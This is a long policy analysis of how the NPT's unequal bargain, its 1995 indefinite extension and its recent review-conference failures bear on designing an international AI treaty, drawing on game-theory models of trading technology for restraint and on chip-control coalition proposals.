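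He found that they were. Before those adjustments, countries with at least one agreement were about 500% more likely to begin a weapons programme and about 360% more likely to acquire weapons. The link was stronger for countries in frequent military disputes. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the risk. He proposed that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper to build, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to try. India's use of the Canadian reactor fits this account.

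These percentages look large partly because the events are rare. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and most countries that signed cooperation agreements never tried, so a few cases can determine the result. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since a government that already wants the option of a bomb has a good reason to seek civilian agreements.

Counting agreements gives equal weight to very different kinds of help. *Importing the Bomb* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or help in building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Kroenig has argued that this sensitive help matters much more than ordinary civilian cooperation.

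*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, sorted the IAEA's own technical cooperation by subject and tested whether countries that received more of it were more likely to pursue weapons since 1968. Assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, had a statistically significant link with weapons programmes. This result is awkward for the IAEA because its safeguards department is supposed to screen out dangerous projects. But governments choose which projects to request, and one considering a bomb would probably ask for help with the fuel cycle. Statistical controls can reduce that problem, but they cannot measure a government's secret intentions.

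Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is the most direct challenge to the general fear that nuclear energy leads to weapons. Miller found that between 1954 and 2000, countries that had power reactors or were building them were not significantly more likely than others to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that an energy programme adds technical skill, but argues that it also attracts attention from foreign intelligence services and makes a country dependent on imported fuel and parts, which gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

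Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, so their results can both be true. A country can sign agreements, train physicists and run a research reactor without having a power station, and so gain skills without the dependence that Miller describes. Together, the studies give good reason for caution about helping countries make fuel, but much less reason to restrict power reactors that run on imported fuel. They offer little support for limiting most of what the IAEA now provides. Its 2026 plans assigned about €3.1 million, or 2.4% of the technical cooperation programme, to the fuel cycle and nuclear waste.

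## Why the nuclear hierarchy came to be seen as permanent

A larger budget could make up for the NPT's disappointing record on peaceful technology, but it could not change which members may have nuclear weapons. The 1967 cut-off date limited that right to five states and excluded every later applicant, and any of the five could veto a change. The division could still end if those five disarmed. According to Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference*, Japan's representative at the early negotiations said the division would become redundant once every state had eliminated its nuclear weapons. But the treaty set no deadline for disarmament, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which removed the only date on which they had to reconsider the arrangement.

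### Disarmament without a deadline

Malaysia's ambassador said that in the first 25 years of Article VI, from 1970 to 1995, the two largest nuclear powers had gone from 38,700 warheads to 40,000, and the other nuclear-weapon states from 400 to almost 1,200, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). His comparison left out the mid-1980s peak of about 70,000 warheads worldwide. The total was falling quickly when he spoke, and it is now about 12,000.

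Article VI deserves only limited credit for this decline. Washington and Moscow negotiated most of the cuts between themselves as the Cold War ended, and neither planned to eliminate its arsenal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must negotiate on nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but it did not suggest a date. At the NPT's review conference in 2000, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, again without a timetable.

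The trend has since reversed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). China is building up its arsenal, and France has announced that it will enlarge its own. None of the five is negotiating disarmament with any of the others, as campaigners and former officials point out in the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026).

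Non-nuclear states, which must accept inspection, also resent that no inspector can report a nuclear-weapon state for failing to negotiate.

### The 1995 conference

Delegates from 175 of the treaty's 178 members met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995 to decide how long it should last. Any option needed the support of a majority of all members, which meant at least 90 states.

Peter Goosen, the South African official in charge of nuclear matters, had drawn up a chart of the options for his government. His colleague du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, lists them:

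- The treaty could continue indefinitely.
- It could continue for one fixed period and then end.
- It could continue for a series of fixed periods, each starting automatically unless members decided otherwise.
- It could continue for a series of fixed periods, each requiring a vote in favour.
- It could continue for fixed periods with conditions attached, such as progress on disarmament.

The United States, its allies and Russia wanted to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Indonesia led a group of 14 states that wanted to extend it for rolling periods of 25 years. Malaysia, one of the group, argued that rolling periods would in effect make the treaty permanent while giving members a legal basis for reviewing what the nuclear powers had done. Nigeria wanted each period to come with a programme of action.

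The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states, might have united behind rolling periods. South Africa helped prevent this. It had been considering a similar plan, with 15-year periods, but changed its mind at a meeting in Pretoria two weeks before the conference. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, favoured a limited extension, but Thabo Mbeki, then deputy president, overruled him. Mbeki said that freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation was like a basic human right, and that the treaty was too important to put at risk. He proposed supporting an indefinite extension alongside a set of principles that would have moral force without being conditions. Goosen and du Preez wrote the first version of the principles overnight.

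Many people suspected that Washington had changed Mbeki's mind. President Clinton and General Colin Powell had both written to President Mandela in February asking for his support, and the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the conference, describes South Africa as being under American and Western pressure. The letters prompted the meeting at which Mbeki made the decision, but Du Preez says they had no direct influence. He helped to write the policy, so he has a reason to present it as South Africa's own, but his account of Mbeki overruling the foreign minister makes it less likely that American pressure alone explains the decision.

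Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, used South Africa's principles as the basis for private talks among about 25 delegations, which went through 11 drafts. Indonesia did not get the rolling extension periods it wanted, but it insisted that members treat the extension, the principles and a stronger review process as one package. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, credit Indonesia and South Africa with linking the three.

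Canada, meanwhile, was collecting signatures for an indefinite extension. It had 103 by the deadline for proposals, and another eight states signed later. That was more than enough for a majority, but the signatures may have overstated the support. Du Preez says delegates from many non-aligned states admitted privately that they had signed without instructions from their governments. Two advocacy groups went through the speeches and found only 63 to 73 states clearly in favour of an unconditional, indefinite extension, with about 92 undecided or preferring something else. Malaysia thought a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Governments that had signed the proposal might well have voted differently in secret, since voting against it openly would have been awkward.

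The conference adopted the package without a vote. On 11 May Dhanapala asked whether anyone objected, and nobody did. Under the decision, the treaty would continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for this. Several delegates who had not objected then criticised the decision. Malaysia called it a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states, and Iraq's representative called the procedure "the tyranny of the majority", according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995).

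### What the non-nuclear states got in return

As part of the package, the nuclear-weapon states committed to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, seek a treaty to end the production of material for bombs, and make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. Members would consider further steps to assure non-nuclear states against nuclear attack. Review conferences would continue every five years, with more preparation, and would cover future steps as well as past conduct.

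Arab states wanted something done about Israel, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Acronym Institute estimates that without these side agreements, perhaps a third of the members would have refused to accept the extension.

Most of the promises remain unfulfilled. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force because it still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, Russia and China. There is no treaty banning the production of fissile material for bombs, and no zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

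States disagree about whether these failures affect the extension. Iran's delegate called it a "conditional indefinite extension", while the nuclear-weapon states treated each decision as separate. Belize compared the five nuclear-weapon states to trustees whose mandate the other members could revoke if they abused it, but the members created no procedure for revoking it. A state that thinks the five have broken their promises can complain at the next conference or leave the treaty, but leaving also means giving up the promises its neighbours made.

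Hanson writes that some non-nuclear states have come to regret agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. They argue that a vote every 25 years would have given the nuclear powers a reason to show progress before each vote. Indonesia warned on the day it was agreed that an indefinite extension would remove "the sense of urgency" from Article VI.

The non-nuclear states gave up less leverage than it might seem, because using it would have meant threatening to let the treaty lapse, and many of them needed the treaty more than the nuclear powers did. If it ended, the United States would still have its arsenal, but South Africa's neighbours would be free to start one. Du Preez accepts that the extension eroded members' leverage, but points out that a 25-year renewal would have come up at the review conference held in 2022, where members failed to reach agreement. If renewal had required a vote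 in favour, the treaty might have ended that year. Automatic renewal would have avoided this danger but put less pressure on the nuclear powers.

On the day after the decision, Dhanapala told the delegates that permanence did not mean "a permanence of unbalanced obligations" or of "nuclear apartheid".

### India's charge of nuclear apartheid

India made the phrase "nuclear apartheid" famous three years later, after it carried out five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests to an American audience in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998).

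Singh argued that every nation's security interests are equally legitimate. If nuclear weapons keep the West safe, he asked, why wouldn't they keep India safe? He noted that allies' nuclear weapons also protected dozens of countries that had none of their own. American guarantees covered NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and by his account only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. He called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". India would accept disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone, but not a rule that allowed only some countries to have nuclear weapons.

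Singh also blamed the 1995 extension. Before it, India could keep the ability to build a bomb without openly building one, because the world had not formally accepted anyone's nuclear weapons. Singh argued that the extension made five arsenals permanently legitimate, since nobody could amend the treaty. He added that China had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme without penalty, leaving India between two nuclear-armed neighbours.

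The argument about double standards is hard to answer because the nuclear powers insisted that their own weapons were necessary for their security while telling others that more weapons would make the world dangerous. China's delegate admitted in 1995 that the treaty was unbalanced and said that its extension should not perpetuate the five states' right to nuclear weapons.

It is much less convincing as an explanation of why India tested. India refused to join in 1968, when the treaty still had a limited term, and tested a device in 1974. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the 1998 tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the country needed nuclear weapons for its security, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition. A critic in Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that the threat to India had decreased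 over the previous decade and that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the decision. The second claim is probably too dismissive, since the desire for recognition was partly a reaction to the treaty's ranking of states. But India responded by claiming the higher rank for itself, and Singh wrote in a section headed "Join the club" that "India is now a nuclear weapons state."

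South Africa had more reason than most countries to object to anything resembling apartheid. Its first government elected by voters of all races nevertheless supported the indefinite extension. Nzo told the conference that criticism of the treaty's inequities was valid but should not undermine the security the treaty provided.

### Why unequal duties could still make members safer

Nzo compared the NPT with what would probably replace it, since a fairer world without any nuclear weapons was not an option in 1995. If the treaty collapsed and more states built bombs, a country with no plans to acquire one would be worse off, even though the inequality it objected to would have decreased.

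Many governments reasoned this way. Belarus, which was giving up the Soviet weapons left on its territory, told the conference that the treaty was imperfect but the only possible basis for complete disarmament (United Nations record, 1995). The chief American negotiator at the conference later wrote that governments' fear that more states would acquire nuclear weapons had helped win the extension (Graham and Shaw, 1998).

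The defence works best for a country whose likely enemies are also members. Lebanon and Syria had promised not to build nuclear weapons, while Israel, their neighbour and enemy, already had them and had made no such promise. Syria told the conference that it could not agree to the extension unless Israel joined. For these two states, Israel's absence from the treaty mattered at least as much as the division of its members into nuclear and non-nuclear states.

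It also does not excuse the nuclear powers, because a treaty can make every member better off and still divide the benefits unfairly.

### Why three review conferences failed

The last three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all ended without an agreed document. The immediate causes were disputes over particular regions, not non-nuclear states' anger over disarmament, though critics of the treaty often cite the three conferences as proof that those states have lost patience.

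In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a plan for a conference on a weapons-free zone in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia rejected references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station.

The 2026 conference failed mainly because of a dispute over Iran. Delegates had cut the draft from 13 pages to eight when they got stuck on a sentence stating that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball report that American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text to the delegates for adoption. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process, according to Chatham House.

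Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) concludes that review conferences should stop focusing on regional issues. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) argues that three failed conferences in a row cannot be a coincidence, and that the deeper cause is that governments increasingly treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate duties.

Goodman explains the deadlocks better. Review conferences work by consensus, so a single government can stop a document that everyone else supports. In 2026, the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Many non-nuclear states were unhappy with the result, but they were not the ones who blocked it.

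BASIC's argument better explains why there was so little worth agreeing on. The 2015 dispute was also directly linked to the treaty's bargain, because the proposed Middle East zone had helped secure the 1995 extension.

The longer record gives little sign that the extension made conferences more likely to fail. IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* (2026), from an Indian defence institute, lists two failures among the four conferences before 1995 and four among the six after it. With so few conferences, that difference could easily be due to chance. The institute attributes the failures of 1980 and 1990 to disputes over disarmament and the modernisation of arsenals, so these disputes could already make a conference fail when the treaty still had a limited term.

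### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

After the 2015 failure, many frustrated non-nuclear states backed negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear weapons. A UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, and it came into force in January 2021, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The treaty applies the same prohibition to every member, with no class of states allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

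By the end of November 2026, 101 countries had joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty or were joining it, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them, and neither were NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection.

The ban treaty held its first review conference at UN headquarters from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Unlike the NPT's members in May, the participants reached consensus. They adopted a declaration that challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons and testing, but put off setting up a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons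 ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

Agreement came more easily because the states with the most to lose were absent. Nearly all the ban treaty's members had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so it adds few new obligations for them. Its supporters hope to make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time. That may happen, but so far the arsenals are growing. An AI treaty that imposed equal limits on everyone could end up in the same position if the United States and China refused to join.

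The states that joined the nuclear ban treaty stayed in the NPT, expressing their resentment by making a stricter commitment rather than threatening to break their existing one. Hanson describes the new treaty as complementary to the NPT, and its members must keep the IAEA safeguards they already had.

### Did resentment change what states did?

Most states seem to have found the hierarchy tolerable, since few have left the NPT or stayed out. The treaty has 191 members, 13 more than when it became permanent in 1995. Only North Korea has left, and it mainly blamed American hostility.

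All four states that voted against the treaty in the General Assembly in 1968 are now members. One of them, Tanzania, joined in 1991. Its delegate said in 1995 that it had waited because the treaty was discriminatory, not because it wanted a bomb. He thought the extension would perpetuate this inequality, but said Tanzania's commitment to the treaty was firm.

Several states have also given up nuclear weapons or attempts to build them. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal before joining the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons they had inherited. Libya abandoned its secret programme in 2003. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the following decade.

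Each state had its own reasons to disarm, so these decisions do not show that the states considered the treaty fair. South Africa's white government was about to lose power and no longer feared a Soviet-backed invasion. Ukraine wanted money and security assurances, and Libya wanted relief from sanctions. The treaty made these choices easier by giving each state a recognised status to adopt and inspectors who could confirm that it had disarmed.

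In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that governments with little interest in a bomb are more likely to join. This supports the view that an unequal treaty can restrain states, but it does not measure how they would have behaved under a fairer one.

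In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), Jeffrey Knopf examined the claim that other states would do more against the spread of nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers disarmed faster. He thought there was probably some effect, but a modest one, because governments have many other reasons for their nuclear policies. Firm evidence is hard to get because every non-nuclear member of the treaty has lived with the same two classes of membership and the same slow disarmament, so researchers can't compare them with similar states under an equal treaty.

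The members that cheated provide little evidence of resentment either. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran had enemies to deter or regional ambitions, which they would also have had under an equal treaty. After inspectors caught them, complaints about double standards were a useful defence. South Korea and Saudi Arabia, which worry American officials today, are reacting mainly to North Korea and Iran.

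Resentment has had a clearer effect on attempts to tighten the rules. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA designed an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force. Brazil declared in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt has long refused the protocol while Israel remains outside the treaty. Malaysia complained at the 2022 review conference that the non-nuclear majority had to bear additional burdens.

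Governments can have other motives for such refusals. Brazil wants to protect the design of its centrifuges and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, so it would have had reasons to limit inspections even if the nuclear powers had disarmed. But because they have not kept their promise to disarm, Brazil has an argument that other non-nuclear states find reasonable, which makes refusing easier.

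The NPT has survived this resistance partly because what counts as a nuclear bomb has not changed since 1968, so its central rule has not needed to change either. An AI treaty's capability thresholds would need frequent revision as models improved and training became cheaper, and each revision would require governments' cooperation. Members that resented their position could withhold that cooperation and let the treaty go out of date within a few years, without breaking any rules.

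## When trading technology for restraint works

A treaty whose rules need frequent revision has to keep giving its members reasons to cooperate, and most designs for an AI agency do this by offering access to technology in return. Game theorists have studied when such a trade lasts, assuming that each government keeps its word only while it gains by doing so.

### A deal between a leader and a laggard

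Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models two rivals, a leader and a laggard, competing over new technologies. Whoever deploys a technology gets most of the benefit, but both rivals bear the danger. Stafford and Trager examine a pact in which the laggard stays out of one dangerous field instead of racing, and the leader shares its discoveries in other fields. No court enforces the pact, so it lasts only as long as both sides prefer it to a race.

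The leader gains by sharing technology if keeping the laggard out of the race is worth more to it than the advantage it gives up. It must also believe that the laggard would start racing again if the sharing stopped. Otherwise, it could get the laggard's restraint without giving anything in return.

Stafford and Trager find that when being first brings a large reward, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard just behind the leader has a good chance of winning and would want a lot in return for giving up that chance, while the leader has no reason to share anything with a laggard too far behind to threaten it.

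The leader may be unable to promise believably that it will keep paying the laggard in money, though money would seem simpler than sharing technology. A laggard that takes the money and stops developing the technology itself falls further behind each year, until the leader can safely stop paying. Shared discoveries keep the laggard's own scientists and industries advancing, so it can still rejoin the race if the leader breaks the deal. Leaders may dislike sharing discoveries because it helps a rival stay able to compete.

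Stafford and Trager also show that neither side needs perfect monitoring. A government thinking of cheating weighs what it would gain against the chance of getting caught and what it would then lose. If the loss is more than twice the gain, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it.

Late detection is a bigger problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies whose capabilities can run ahead of safety research, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, a disaster becomes possible only once the more advanced company's capabilities exceed the level that safety research can handle. The risk may grow the further they exceed it, and a disaster would end both companies' profits.

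If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research without any government making them, and racing is no longer a stable outcome. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Inspectors can therefore miss some violations, but a year's delay in finding a large one would be too long.

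American opponents of a treaty would also notice that, in this model, restraint means a company in the lead eventually stops and waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter the race and leads rational players to deploy too early under a wider range of conditions. It assumes that the winner takes almost everything, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model both companies keep earning money until disaster strikes. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* similarly finds that races are usually at least as dangerous, and often more dangerous, when a small lead matters more. Sharing technology might therefore help by making second place worth having, a benefit that has little to do with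 trading it for restraint.

The leader and laggard in Stafford and Trager's model could be the United States and China, or perhaps China and India in a few years. Most developing states are too far behind for the leader to need their restraint, so we need a different model to explain why anyone would offer them a deal.

### Great powers that enforce a treaty together

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) models the NPT as both a "grand bargain" and a cartel of nuclear powers. In this model, most states joined willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and the superpowers had to force them to do without it. The superpowers could coerce a few states but not dozens, so they needed the bargain to keep most states from seeking the bomb. The bargain also had to be backed by coercion, because a state will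 not give up the bomb if it expects its neighbour to get one.

Coercion worked only if both superpowers took part. If the United States punished a state and the Soviet Union then offered it protection, the Soviet Union would gain an ally and the United States would be worse off. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement "collusion" because the superpowers agreed to it privately and it disadvantaged other states.

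They argue that the superpowers could have promoted such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. France and China then got the bomb and became much harder for their patrons to manage. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States, which pushed both sides to settle their differences in Europe. He also stresses Soviet fear of a West German bomb, citing a Soviet diplomat who thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb "would not cause any serious international tension", whereas a West German one could lead to a third world war. The Soviet Union did not criticise India when it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

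Nuti's evidence shows that the great powers enforced the NPT most firmly where their own security was at stake. Pakistan could not count on them to stop India, and other countries that hope a treaty will restrain their neighbours may face the same problem.

In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) suggests using the same self-interest to control autonomous weapons. A treaty would authorise a few states to develop them, and those states would police everyone else to protect their special status. States that abstained would receive security guarantees.

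For such a trade to work in AI, the United States and China would have to stop supplying other countries with whatever the treaty restricted. They now compete to supply those countries, China with open-weight models and the United States with chips. This is more like the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed to export nuclear technology, than 1968, when they agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

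### An example with numbers

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes the NPT as a contract in which the nuclear powers buy other states' restraint. A state accepts if

payment for joining + penalty for refusing ≥ value of its own programme − cost of that programme.

Verdier assumes that everyone believes the promises of technology in exchange for restraint. Given the NPT's record on sharing peaceful nuclear technology, a government would be wise to discount the value of any promised technology by the chance that it won't arrive.

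In an invented example, an agency offers a state access to AI worth 100. The state's own programme would be worth 90 and cost 30, for a net value of 60, so the state joins only if it thinks the agency is more than 60% likely to deliver. If it thinks delivery is 80% likely, the offer is worth 80 and the state joins. At 50%, the offer is worth 50 and the state stays out.

| Case | Joining is worth | Staying out is worth | Decision |
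|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery is 80% likely | 80 | 60 | Join |
| Delivery is 50% likely | 50 | 60 | Stay out |
| Delivery is 50% likely, but the state could restart its programme, for a net value of 30, if the promise failed | 65 | 60 | Join |
| Delivery is 50% likely, and the leaders impose a penalty of 15 for staying out | 50 | 45 | Join |
| Delivery is 10% likely, and the state's own programme has a net value of only 5 | 10 | 5 | Join |

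The agency would have to promise more than 120 to win back the doubtful state. It might give up less by letting the state keep the means to restart its programme, which is close to what Stafford and Trager's pact does. A penalty also works in theory, though a state that joins under threat is unlikely to help when the rules need revising.

The last row describes most developing states. They have so little to give up that a vague promise is enough to get them to agree, and a leading state that knows this will not offer much more.

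The example leaves out the security that a state gains from other members' restraint. Adding 15 for that security would persuade the doubtful state to join after all, but most developing states could expect less security from an AI treaty than from the NPT.

Verdier's contract also explains why states with different alternatives got different terms. Mexico, Peru and Senegal had little use for a bomb and joined on the treaty's terms alone. A single offer generous enough for the most reluctant state would have given these three more than they needed to join, so the superpowers added private deals only where necessary. When South Korea planned to buy a plutonium plant from France in the 1970s, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its forces in the country. No offer was enough for India. An AI agency might publish one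 set of benefits for everyone while the leading states negotiated separately with India, Brazil or the Gulf states.

### How either side could break the deal

A leading state might stop delivering the promised technology once other states have given up their AI programmes. Those states could take years to restart, because their engineers would have found other jobs and their chips would be out of date. The leader would know this and might cut its aid at the next budget review.

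The recipient might also leave the treaty. A few years of training and shared models could make it much better at building AI, and it could then use those skills for whatever the treaty had restricted.

Fixing one of these problems tends to make the other worse. Technology that the recipient can keep, such as model weights, protects it if the leader changes its mind, but also gives it less reason to stay in the agreement. The recipient has a reason to stay if it instead gets a service that the leader can switch off, but then it has no such protection.

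The United States and North Korea ran into both problems. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, the first due around 2003. Builders did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. North Korea restarted its old reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. Each government said the other had broken the agreement first.

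The freeze had left North Korea's reactor intact, so North Korea kept the kind of threat that Stafford and Trager think a laggard needs. Events proved the threat was real, but it did not get the new reactors built on time or stop North Korea from cheating. Stafford and Trager's model shows when two governments could sustain such a deal, but actual governments also face elections, hostile legislatures and late contractors.

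In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares one kind of technology so that the laggard will leave another alone, but the two are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Nuclear negotiators could separate them fairly well, because a country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without learning to enrich uranium. Engineers who learn to adapt an AI model for diagnosing crop diseases, however, have learned much of what they need to adapt one for finding flaws in software. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022), a model of countries that both produce wealth and fight over it, finds that a leader may refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology. The leader would probably still share finished applications, but these do little for a country that wants to build its own.

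A longer treaty may discourage cheating, since governments that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose by it. But Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) points out that states also bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time, and may delay agreement in the hope of a better deal. Italy and Japan behaved much like this in 1967 when they fought over how long the NPT should last.

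### What developing states can bargain with

Several states that negotiated over the NPT could credibly say they might build a bomb. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that his country could do so "rather quickly and quite easily", as Verdier recounts. Among developing states, only China can say the same about a frontier model today, though India may be able to later, so the others have to bargain with something else.

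The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines around 70% of the world's cobalt. In February 2025 it suspended exports, and the price rose sharply. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so an embargo would hurt carmakers long before AI companies. Rare earths gave China much more leverage that year because it mines them and also refines about 90% of the world's supply. After Beijing announced tighter export rules in October 2025, Washington agreed to suspend a rule that had widened its own export controls for a year. Lamola's demand for more mineral processing in Africa therefore makes sense as a bargaining strategy, but refineries take years to build and need cheap electricity.

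Developing countries also buy AI, and although most spend too little to matter much to an American company's revenue, their choice of supplier has political value. According to GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, people now associated with the Trump administration want to promote American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. India can use its choice of supplier to bargain on its own. Smaller countries would do better to buy together, as Latin American governments have long done with vaccines.

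A country with land and spare electricity can offer sites for data centres. Malaysia has attracted many of them, and the United Arab Emirates, which is rich but belongs to the Group of 77, agreed with the United States in 2025 to host a very large campus. The host's bargaining position improves once the site is built, because a company cannot move a power station. But the United States still decides which chips may go there, and its November 2026 rule also covers whom the data centre may serve. The poorest countries have little to offer because their power supply is unreliable.

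Votes are the one asset every state has. The 134 members of the developing countries' bloc can carry any ordinary resolution in the General Assembly, but they can't make the United States obey it. Their votes give them more leverage when a leading state needs them, as the nuclear powers did in 1995 when they wanted to extend the NPT. Developing states would have similar leverage over an AI treaty only if it required their consent again later.

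Developing nations' best option at present may be to turn to a rival supplier. WAICO gives them an alternative, and American officials know it. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) finds that buyers of nuclear technology did well when suppliers competed, because they could play one off against another, and did worse once the suppliers formed a cartel. According to a review of her article by H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum, she predicts that nuclear supply will be hardest to control in a world with several great powers.

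Gheorghe's finding is a problem for anyone who wants an agency to provide both safety and access. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that a non-proliferation treaty works only if the great powers stop competing for clients. If the United States and China agreed to control frontier AI together, developing states would immediately lose much of their leverage. They would do better to get their benefits written into the agreement before then.

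### A coalition that controls chips

Some designers of AI treaties think that leading states could manage without most other countries' consent. One example is the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit which believes that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with present methods would cause human extinction. The team proposes an international agreement to halt that work, led by the United States and China and joined by countries key to the chip industry, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

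Its argument rests on how few companies can make advanced chips. Besides TSMC and the American designers, the industry depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and on three Korean and American companies that make most of the specialised memory. If the governments that host these companies acted together, nobody else could make comparable chips for a long time. Chips already outside the coalition would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

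Members would gather their own chips in monitored data centres and stop non-members from renting them for forbidden work. They would also ban their citizens from funding, teaching or assisting such research anywhere. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of compliance. Non-members could not buy the chips or sell AI services to members. If a non-member seemed to be building superintelligence, the coalition would first impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable that country's hardware.

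The plan guards more thoroughly than the NPT did against a recipient leaving. A departing member would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence.

Other proposals use chips less forcefully. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* summarises Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition probably led by the United States would share benefits to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation".

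The MIRI team is right that a treaty doesn't need the signature of a country with no advanced chips and no way to make them. But the team accepts that non-members could attract researchers, host secret projects for members, and need expensive monitoring even if they were harmless. This gives a small state a little leverage, because leaving it out would mean more trouble and expense for the coalition than including it.

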